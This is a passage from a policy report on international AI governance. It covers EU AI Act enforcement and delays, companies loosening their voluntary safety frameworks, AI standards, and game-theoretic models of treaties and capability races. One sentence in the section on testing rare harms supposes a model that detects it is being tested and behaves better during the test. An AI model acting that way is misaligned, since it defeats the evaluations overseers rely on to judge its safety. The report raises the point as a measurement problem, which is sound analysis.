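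The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties and has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The power to fine is four months old, so its effect on companies is still hard to judge.

The code of practice connects this law to the promises made in Seoul. A company that signs the code must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses must still meet the act's requirements in some other way.

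The European Union has already delayed some of the act's deadlines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the act, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, which are defined by how people use AI rather than by how capable a model is. The National Law Review reports that the duties for AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and similar fields now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

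The official reasons included giving companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Although the Omnibus weakened some rules, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it kept the duties for general-purpose models, added new prohibited uses and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### The European case for binding rules

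The argument for following the European approach has three premises:

1. Companies that compete in a market will provide less safety than society needs.
2. Voluntary pledges to provide more will lapse under the same competition.
3. Companies that want access to a large market will follow its rules worldwide.

If all three hold, the European Union can raise AI safety far beyond its borders by legally requiring it at home, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

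**Companies provide too little safety.** A developer that delays a model for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay. But if the testing prevents the model from helping someone attack a hospital, most of the benefit goes to patients who have never paid the developer. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it gives companies a reason to test less than the public would want.

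The objection is that companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Businesses don't want to buy unreliable models, and a disaster could bring lawsuits and ruin a company's reputation. The frameworks give some support to both sides. Stelling and colleagues found that the best commitments on preventing model theft were much more precise than the best ones on preventing misuse, scoring 74 percent against 40 percent. A stolen model hurts its developer directly, while misuse mostly hurts other people, so the externality argument predicts this gap. But Stelling and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, which is that companies could borrow established methods from cybersecurity. And among their earlier pledges, companies did worst at keeping the one to protect model weights, which is odd if self-interest is enough to produce good security.

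The premise seems sound for rare and very large harms, where the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. It is weaker for everyday reliability. Even where it holds, it shows only that some public intervention would help. Governments could instead make developers pay for harm after the fact, so regulators would not have to decide in advance how much testing is enough.

**Pledges lapse under competition.** The clearest case is Anthropic, whose original policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that dropped the pledge. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had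 both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Other companies also loosened their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how little a release would add to the risk that competitors already create. Anthropic and Meta have used other forms of this rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such rules, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

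*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar result for pledges about speed. It applies a model of racing laboratories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord asks the companies for internal controls and audits. In the model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, though audits could increase companies' safety effort. But if audits make safety research more productive, the laboratories respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

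One objection to this premise is that a company can change a promise without breaking it. It may learn that its first thresholds made little sense, or it may simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same. Anthropic published long explanations for its change. Pledges also spread despite competition. More than half of the twelve companies in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* announced their frameworks in 2025, when competition was already intense.

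Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company's revision reflects learning or backsliding. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified the changes that Stelling and colleagues examined, and Anthropic's explanation was incomplete. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares versions of companies' frameworks, found that a promise about deleting model weights had disappeared, although the accompanying post announced only the end of hard unilateral commitments in general. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised an earlier version in May 2025. The evidence for this premise is strong for promises that would slow a company down, but much weaker for those that are easy to keep.

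**Access to the European market spreads European rules abroad.** The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply European rules to all their customers because separate versions would cost too much, or other governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

The first route depends on whether a company can offer different versions of its product in different markets. It can't easily vary a model's training and security this way. If a developer tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge and retrains it to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil get the safer model too. But the developer can label AI-generated images for European users only. A company can also keep a product out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming text-and-image model in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

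European law has not obviously strengthened what AI companies promise people outside the EU. xAI weakened its framework in the same month that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The EU's AI Office may have a stricter, unpublished version, but then people in other countries cannot hold the company to it.

As for the second route, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that resemble the European rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The idea for these frameworks began with the companies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the voluntary versions as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European laws. The three laws may therefore be similar because they share a source, in which case they are poor evidence that market access led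 the two states to follow Europe.

This is the weakest of the three premises. It is plausible for tests and security measures, but only for models that companies sell in Europe.

The Omnibus creates another problem for the European case. Binding law is supposed to be better than a pledge because it holds firm, but this law looks less firm than promised, since lawmakers postponed its main duties six days before they were due to apply. Companies that prepared early bore costs that their slower rivals avoided. Foreign governments thinking of copying the high-risk rules will also have to wait until at least December 2027 to see how they work.

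The European Union declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, so any delay to the act also delays much of what the EU promised under the convention.

Still, the delay differed from the changes at xAI. The European Union needed approval from its parliament and member governments, took from autumn 2025 to July 2026, and published the exact changes with new dates. The deferral shows that governments can loosen binding rules under pressure, but that the process is slow and public. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the act keeps its basic approach of matching rules to risk.

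### The case for voluntary rules

Governments can agree on voluntary rules quickly, and such rules are easier to rewrite than laws. The Seoul commitments came six months after Bletchley, and most signatories had frameworks within a year. The European Commission proposed the binding AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of product the first draft had barely considered.

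However, a norm that is signed quickly may still take effect slowly. The G7 agreed on its Hiroshima code in 2023 but had no reporting system until 2025, and eight of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed a deadline they had accepted.

Voluntary rules can also attract members who would reject a law. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the signatures of both American and Chinese companies as particularly significant, because their countries regulate technology so differently. No binding agreement on frontier AI has included both countries. But none of the three Chinese signatories went on to publish a framework, so the wider membership achieved less than it seemed to.

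Treaties face the same trade-off. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting in which states negotiated the convention affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. The convention lets each state choose its own measures for companies, which gives states less reason to stay out. It also has broad exemptions for security, yet only the European Union had ratified it by late October 2026. Softer terms may be needed for wide membership, but they evidently don't guarantee it.

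The strongest reason for voluntary rules is probably that nobody yet knows which rules are right. Stelling and colleagues found that the industry's best practices combined would score only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest combined score in their four areas, and they suggest that the methods may not exist yet. A law that fixed today's thresholds could force companies to spend money on the wrong tests for years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed thresholds could also put careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards.

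Letting companies revise their commitments is valuable only if outsiders can see why they made each change. The Seoul text already calls for companies to publish their reasons for changes, and keeping a public log of each change would take very little effort. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that pose extreme risks but said at the time that formal regulation would have to back it up.

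California has tried a compromise, in which a company writes its own framework and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. This lets companies revise their frameworks but still penalizes broken promises. But the compromise also encourages vagueness, because it is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise only to "consider" a pause, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. The European code of practice handles this problem better because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Governments that want to keep frameworks voluntary but make them effective would need at least to set minimum content that companies cannot opt out of and give someone outside the company the right to ask why its framework changed.

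## Technical standards and who writes them

Lawmakers often set a broad duty and leave the details to a technical standard. Under the AI Act, for example, the developer of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, and a committee of engineers has written a standard for what that involves. Governments that can't agree on a law may still be able to share a standard, since no parliament has to ratify it. Bilel Jamoussi, a standards official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), calls international standards the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

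### Three ways of making a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American member, ANSI, is a private association, while China's is a government agency. A standard normally goes through five steps:

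1. A national body or a committee proposes a topic. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and several of them must offer experts.
2. The experts write a working draft. Many of them work for companies that will later use the standard.
3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it until no serious objection remains.
4. National bodies vote on a draft international standard over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
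5. If the text has changed on technical points, members vote once more. ISO and IEC then publish it.

Developing a standard commonly takes about three years. Each country has one vote, so a large country gains influence mainly by sending more experts to write the working draft.

The ITU is a UN agency with 194 member states, though hundreds of companies and universities also take part in its technical work. A ministry or company submits a proposal to one of the ITU's study groups, whose members revise the draft at their meetings. Once the group consents to the text, the ITU posts it for four weeks of comments. If nobody objects on substance, it becomes an ITU "Recommendation" without a vote. Texts with regulatory consequences go through a slower procedure, in which the member states decide.

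The ITU's benchmark for foundation models, F.748.44, took the fast route. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, so the term covers frontier models and many weaker ones. The study group consented on 24 January 2025 and approval followed on 16 March, according to the record for ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). The ITU registered the project in June 2024, so the process took less than nine months. A government with no engineer following the drafts could easily have missed its chance to object.

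CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies, are associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries, including seven outside the European Union. A standard that supports EU law starts with a request from the European Commission. The national bodies then comment on a draft and vote on the final text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. The law then presumes that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, a rule the Commission cited in its request for AI standards. A developer may use another method, but has to prove that it works.

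JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, finished EN 18286, its first standard written for the AI Act, in 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to the national bodies in October 2025, and their final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October. That was ten weeks after the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start. The European Union (2026) cited the late standards when it postponed those duties.

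Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt European standards as national standards without changing them. The British member therefore sells EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), as a British Standard, although the AI Act is not law in the UK.

### What four standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, decide how much risk it will accept, assess its risks and treat them. The organisation must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to explain which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others. An outside auditor can certify compliance without testing the organisation's AI models.

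**EN 18286** has a similar structure but gives companies less freedom. Under 42001 a company largely sets its own objectives, whereas the European draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for developers. The draft covers testing, data management, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system could affect. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard is for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. The Commission's code of practice, not this standard, covers severe risks from frontier models.

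ITU-T F.748.44 is a framework for testing models on understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Testers can grade the answers automatically or by hand. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes test sets that mix multiple-choice and open questions at several levels of difficulty. The stated purpose is to make models comparable and help buyers choose among them. The contents include no heading for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the standard is closer to a consumer test than a safety test.

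**GB/T 45654**, the Chinese national standard for generative AI services, has been in effect since 1 November 2025. Its drafters came from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, eight named kinds of discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. Like its 2024 forerunner, the standard tells assessors how many items to check and what share must pass. The Standardization Administration of China gives these figures:

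| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
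| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The standard is meant to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so it matters more than its nominally voluntary status suggests. Even so, the English translation's American editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

### Process and performance

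ISO/IEC 42001 and most of EN 18286 are process standards, which require a company to follow procedures such as keeping and reviewing a register of risks. The Chinese rules on models' answers are a performance standard, which sets a fixed limit on the share of tests a model may fail. A company can follow all the required procedures and still have a model that fails too many tests, or the reverse.

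A hypothetical company sells a chatbot to the Chinese public and to European employers, who use it to screen job applicants. The company keeps complete records and passes an audit against the European standard EN 18286. In the Chinese test, 150 of the 1,000 sampled questions concern state power, national unity and the country's image. The model gives unacceptable answers to 110 of these and to 10 of the other 850, so it scores 88 percent and fails. On the other 850 questions alone, it would have scored 98.8 percent.

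Company B's model gives 940 acceptable answers, or 94 percent. It refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97 percent) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3 percent), so it passes China's tests of its answers. But the company has no procedure for monitoring its product after sale, and it fails the European audit. Neither the tests nor the audit shows which chatbot is more likely to help someone make a weapon.

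Process standards are easier to share because governments don't have to agree on what a model should say. A Chinese company and a French company can both keep a risk register and list different risks in it. An audit of procedures also reveals little about what a model can do, which matters to rivals. The standards don't need rewriting whenever models improve, either. The drawback is that a company can assess a serious risk, record it, accept it and still be certified.

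To share a performance standard, governments would have to agree on the questions, the languages, the acceptable answers and the graders. Even China's standard does not fix the questions. Each company builds its own question bank and should update it at least monthly, so two models that both score 92 percent may have answered different questions. Scores also depend partly on chance. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time should fail, but it would reach the passing mark of 900 out of 1,000 in about one sample in six.

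### When one country could accept another's tests

Mutual recognition saves a company from paying for the same test in every market. Governments usually agree on a standard first, then on which laboratories are competent to test against it, and only then accept each other's results. About 30 governments, including the United States but not China, do this for the security of computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. For most products they accept only fairly basic evaluations from abroad, and each government handles the more demanding ones itself.

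ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can already be recognised abroad because the organisations that approve auditors have agreements with one another, but test results for AI models can't yet. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report on its 2025 work, names consistent testing methods as a main aim of international collaboration. At a workshop it describes, participants were still identifying the gaps in the world's testing capacity.

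A more modest agreement could cover measurements and let each government judge the results. In the example above, a laboratory could report Company A's failures separately for each of the 31 risks. A European regulator could then ignore the political ones and look at the 10 failures in the other 850 answers. The regulator would still need to see the questions and know who graded the answers. This approach would work for discrimination or privacy, where European and Chinese regulators share some concerns, but it would be of little use for frontier risks, because none of the 31 categories is specifically about biological weapons or a model that evades its operators.

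### The contest over venue

The United States wants companies to lead the writing of standards. NIST, the American standards agency, has an initiative on AI agents that promotes industry-led standards, open-source protocols and American leadership in international bodies. On the initiative's page, NIST lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. American companies build most of the leading models, so the United States benefits when companies draft the standards. ANSI, the American national standards institute, also runs the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards.

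But under Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models, the Treasury and two security agencies take the lead and NIST has only a consultative role, as Tanner and colleagues point out. The order also doesn't directly mention testing. American standards experts may therefore be less involved with the most capable models than their counterparts abroad would expect.

China is active in the ITU, where ministries and state-owned companies can submit drafts directly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Mobile and two Chinese research institutes proposed the general framework that accompanies F.748.44 to the study group in September 2025, according to an ITU document list (2025). China Telecom and China's industry ministry helped propose a standard on multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text (ITU, 2025). Arnaud Taddei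 of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of the Chinese, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

In the same week of July 2026, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at the ITU's summit in Geneva. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks. Stokel-Walker reports that F.748.44 is also becoming a working test system, which its backers call global public infrastructure. The test system would matter more than the written standard, because the standard describes qualities in general terms and whoever runs the system can choose the test questions.

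Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Chinese standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete. They also note that CAICT's safety benchmark has a "content safety" category, which covers "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty. They recommend that the United States take part in international bodies and shape the results.

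The evidence for political influence is mixed. None of the six qualities in F.748.44 is political, and a test of reasoning or robustness can be useful whoever proposed it. ITU Recommendations are voluntary, and the organisation's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. The risk is that politics will influence later choices of test questions, especially if a government with few experts of its own adopts CAICT's question sets along with the standard. Publishing the questions, or at least the categories, and letting several countries grade the answers would address this. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes. Washington is unlikely to accept a state-backed Chinese academy as independent, and Beijing would probably object to an American company for the same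 reason.

The ITU is likely to do more on AI. At its conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 member states agreed on priorities that include AI, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). The agreement covers the ITU's work programme and doesn't require anyone to use the resulting standards.

### Separate standards for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a trip or changing a company's software. Agents from different companies increasingly need to interact, so each has to check who operates the other and what the other is allowed to do. If China and the United States adopt different standards for these checks, their agents may be unable to work together.

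China moved first at the national level. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator released a seven-part standard with a single identity system for AI agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). The standard also covers how agents find one another, collaborate and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). American companies have mostly relied on open protocols started by Anthropic and Google, an approach that NIST's initiative supports.

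The ITU is trying to bridge the two. In July it set up a focus group on verifying agents' identity, backed by Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an ITU initiative on the subject, went to a Chinese internet conference in November to learn how Chinese agents could work with foreign ones, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Days earlier, the American government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

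Separate Chinese and American standards for identifying AI agents would make it harder to trace an agent that causes harm across borders. If an agent registered in China damaged an American company's records, the company would need to find out who was running it, and an identity code that only Chinese systems can read would not help. The two countries don't need identical standards, because engineers could build a gateway that translates between their systems. They would need to agree on a few fields, such as the operator's name and an emergency contact. Getting each country to trust the other's registry would be harder.

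### Whether standards are the most practical route

Several facts support Jamoussi's claim. Rivals already sit on the same committees, and F.748.44 took less than nine months, while the Council of Europe's treaty still needs ratifications. Standards can also spread without a political decision, because customers ask for them. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said in July that standards give companies credibility and access to markets. But he also said consensus has become much harder to reach, and EN 18286 took about three years from the Commission's first request.

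The stronger objection is that nobody has settled how to measure frontier risks. According to UK AISI, the British institute, the network of government institutes is still working on how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings under which a model runs and how testers score it. Tanner and colleagues found that both the UN panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* identify gaps in measuring risks before release. A measurement is useful only once people agree on its unit, and there is no agreed unit yet for how much a model helps with biological weapons.

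Rare harms make the problem worse. A pass mark of 90 percent may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would allow 100 dangerous answers in 1,000. Even if a standard permitted none, a model that gave no dangerous answer in 1,000 random attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a dangerous answer. Even that would be little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker, who keeps trying until some wording works. The result would also be unreliable if the model detected the test and behaved better during it.

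Standards bodies could still work on frontier models by standardising how tests are reported before they set a pass mark. They could require testers to record the model's version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, the help it was given and the method of scoring. Such a standard would mostly govern process, so it would be easier to agree on, and it would let one laboratory repeat another's work. Setting a numerical limit now would be riskier, because a government might accept a certificate in place of its own investigation. Company A's regulator can at least see that 88 percent is a failure. If a model passed a test that missed the dangerous cases, the problem would be harder to notice, especially for the many countries that have no laboratory to check the result.

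## Why states that want a common rule can still fail to agree

Two governments that both want a shared rule on AI can still fail to agree on one, because they may disagree about whose rule to use or each may expect the other to break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as separate problems. The distinction is useful because inspectors who can detect violations still can't settle whose rule is better.

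### Choosing between two standards

Suppose the United States has a standard for identifying AI agents, called A, and China has another, called B. Either would let agents from both countries work together, but each government prefers its own because its companies already use it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The figures are illustrative.

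| | China adopts A | China adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| US adopts A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| US adopts B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Once both countries use A, neither gains by switching on its own, since China would drop from 2 to 1 and the United States from 4 to 1. The same is true of B. Both countries would therefore have reason to keep either agreement, but they may struggle to reach one. If the governments had to choose simultaneously and without talking, then in one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) each would choose its own preferred standard three times out of four. They would fail to match 62.5 percent of the time, and each would average 1.75, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's standard.

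When states want a common rule but disagree about which one, national power can decide the result. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this argument in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*, about broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite imaging. States in these fields were arguing over which of several efficient arrangements to adopt, each better for some states than for others, rather than trying to escape an outcome they all disliked. Where power was lopsided and states shared no basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and satellite imaging, they made no common rules. They did make rules where no state could get its way alone, as with radio frequencies, and changed them when the balance of power shifted.

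In the table, a government can use its power by moving first. If American companies sell agents built on A around the world before China commits, China's best remaining choice is A. A government can also change the numbers. If Washington made access to American customers conditional on A, failing to match might be worth −2 to China instead of 1. *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (Farrell, 2024), whose title uses the old name for this game, recalls Jack Knight's similar argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

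Krasner's cases suggest that governments will agree on some AI rules but not others. Tracing an AI agent across a border requires both countries to cooperate, as avoiding radio interference does, so common rules seem likely, on terms that favour the stronger side. Rules on political content look more like those on broadcasting, where governments never agreed on a common principle.

### Keeping a rule that it pays to break

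Suppose two countries agree to hold back their most capable models until the models pass a long set of tests. If one government secretly lets its companies skip the tests, it gains a lead while the other waits.

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. In a single round, both would therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by complying. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination problem.

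An agreement that would fail in a single round can hold if the governments face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round. Suppose each government complies until it detects cheating, then stops cooperating for good. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. With d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.9 today. Let k be the number of rounds in which a cheater profits before the other side detects it.

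1. A government that always complies gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d).
2. A government that cheats gets 4 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every later round, which adds up to (4 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, so the agreement holds if dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Smallest d that sustains the agreement | Value of cheating if d = 0.7 (complying is worth 10) |
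|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 10.9 |

Transparency reduces k, the number of rounds it takes to detect cheating. Measures such as open test records or inspections of data centres show a government sooner whether the other is complying, so the agreement can hold between less patient governments. With patience of d = 0.7, a government would comply if detection took three rounds but cheat if it took four. Greater patience can partly make up for slow detection. With d = 0.9, a government would still comply if detection took ten rounds.

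The threat of punishment may be too weak to prevent cheating, because a government that catches the other cheating might prefer to forgive it and go back to earning 3 a round. A government that expects to be forgiven has less reason to fear being caught.

States that want a common rule may still fail to agree on how to monitor it. Coe and Vaynman's 2020 study of why arms control is so rare concluded that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. An essay in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI and adds a second difficulty. Some arms treaties depend on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, but states may have no such basis for restraint in an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

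Growing computing power can also weaken an agreement over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, and a 32 percent chance of detection within that time would deter it. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have more chips even though its models had not improved. The leader would have less time to respond, so both countries would have to pay for closer monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs instead of estimating them, so the exact dates mean little, but the model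 shows why monitoring that detects cheating fast enough when leaders sign a treaty may be too slow later.

### Patience makes the terms harder to settle

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that in almost every agreement, states first bargain over the terms and then decide whether to keep them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat each AI dispute as only a bargaining problem or only an enforcement problem. Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two deals are possible, each side holds out for the one it prefers, and whoever gives in first accepts the deal it likes less.

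A patient government is less tempted to cheat, but it also has more reason to fight over terms that it may have to live with for decades. In the standards table, each side loses 1 a year by holding out, the difference between the rival's standard and no common standard, while winning brings an extra 2 a year from then on. By Fearon's formula, if neither side gives in at once, the average wait is 1/r years, where r is the yearly discount rate. The wait is 10 years at a rate of 10 percent, and 20 years if governments are more patient and the rate is 5 percent.

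The wait is shorter when the lack of a deal does more harm. In one of his examples, each side loses five times the gap between the two deals by going without an agreement, and the average wait at 10 percent is one year. By this reasoning, a serious AI incident could speed up long-running talks by showing both sides the harm of having no rule.

Fearon's model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can compromise. For instance, a gateway between American and Chinese agent standards would spare both countries from having to choose one standard over the other. Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay once compromise offers are possible. Long standoffs can still happen, because a government may hold out to prove that it does not need the deal.

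He also pointed out a bias in the evidence. Studies of past negotiations, such as the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, found little sign that governments worried about cheating. But governments that expect cheating have no reason to bargain seriously. They may sign something vague for political reasons, or discuss how to make monitoring work. So the record of completed treaties probably understates how much the fear of cheating matters.

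The AI declarations since Bletchley may be vague because governments have little reason to fight over the exact wording of a text that nobody expects to enforce. Engineers spent about three years on EN 18286, a standard the European Union can back with law, while leaders have agreed on "human control" without defining it. The vagueness could also come from a real disagreement that diplomats chose to hide, and the texts alone can't show which explanation is right.

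States can also fail to agree when the balance of power is likely to change. Tingley found that a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the more its rival cares about the future, the more reason the rival has to choose conflict now. A government that fears losing its lead in AI might therefore refuse a deal even if today's terms suit it.

### A race in which information can raise the danger

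If faster detection helps to keep an agreement, it might seem that rivals should tell each other as much as possible. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a less comfortable result for rivals who have no agreement. Their model of a race to build the first very powerful AI has these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
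- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, for "enmity", runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

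As one would expect, more enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and more teams usually do. A high μ lowers it, because teams then win mainly by skill and gain little from skimping on safety. The effect of information is less obvious. The percentages below are the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
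|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot and enmity is high (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Cutting corners matters more and enmity is lower (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both capabilities are known, the leader can work out how much safety it must give up to deter its rival from undercutting it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e. If the lead is 0.1 and e is 1, the leader keeps a tenth of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A team that knew nothing about either capability couldn't tell that the race was close, so it would have less reason to take such a risk.

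Ignorance on both sides is safest in both rows, but it is hardly an option today because leading developers know roughly what their own models can do. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, where sharing information raises the risk in one row and lowers it in the other. According to the paper, the order depends on enmity and on how much skill counts, so the results do not support a general rule of secrecy.

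Later work weakened the case for secrecy further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, allowing for luck. In their model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. People disagree about whether frontier AI is such a race. Those who expect the first highly capable AI to give its owner lasting dominance have more reason to worry about revealing a close contest.

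### What rivals can tell each other more safely

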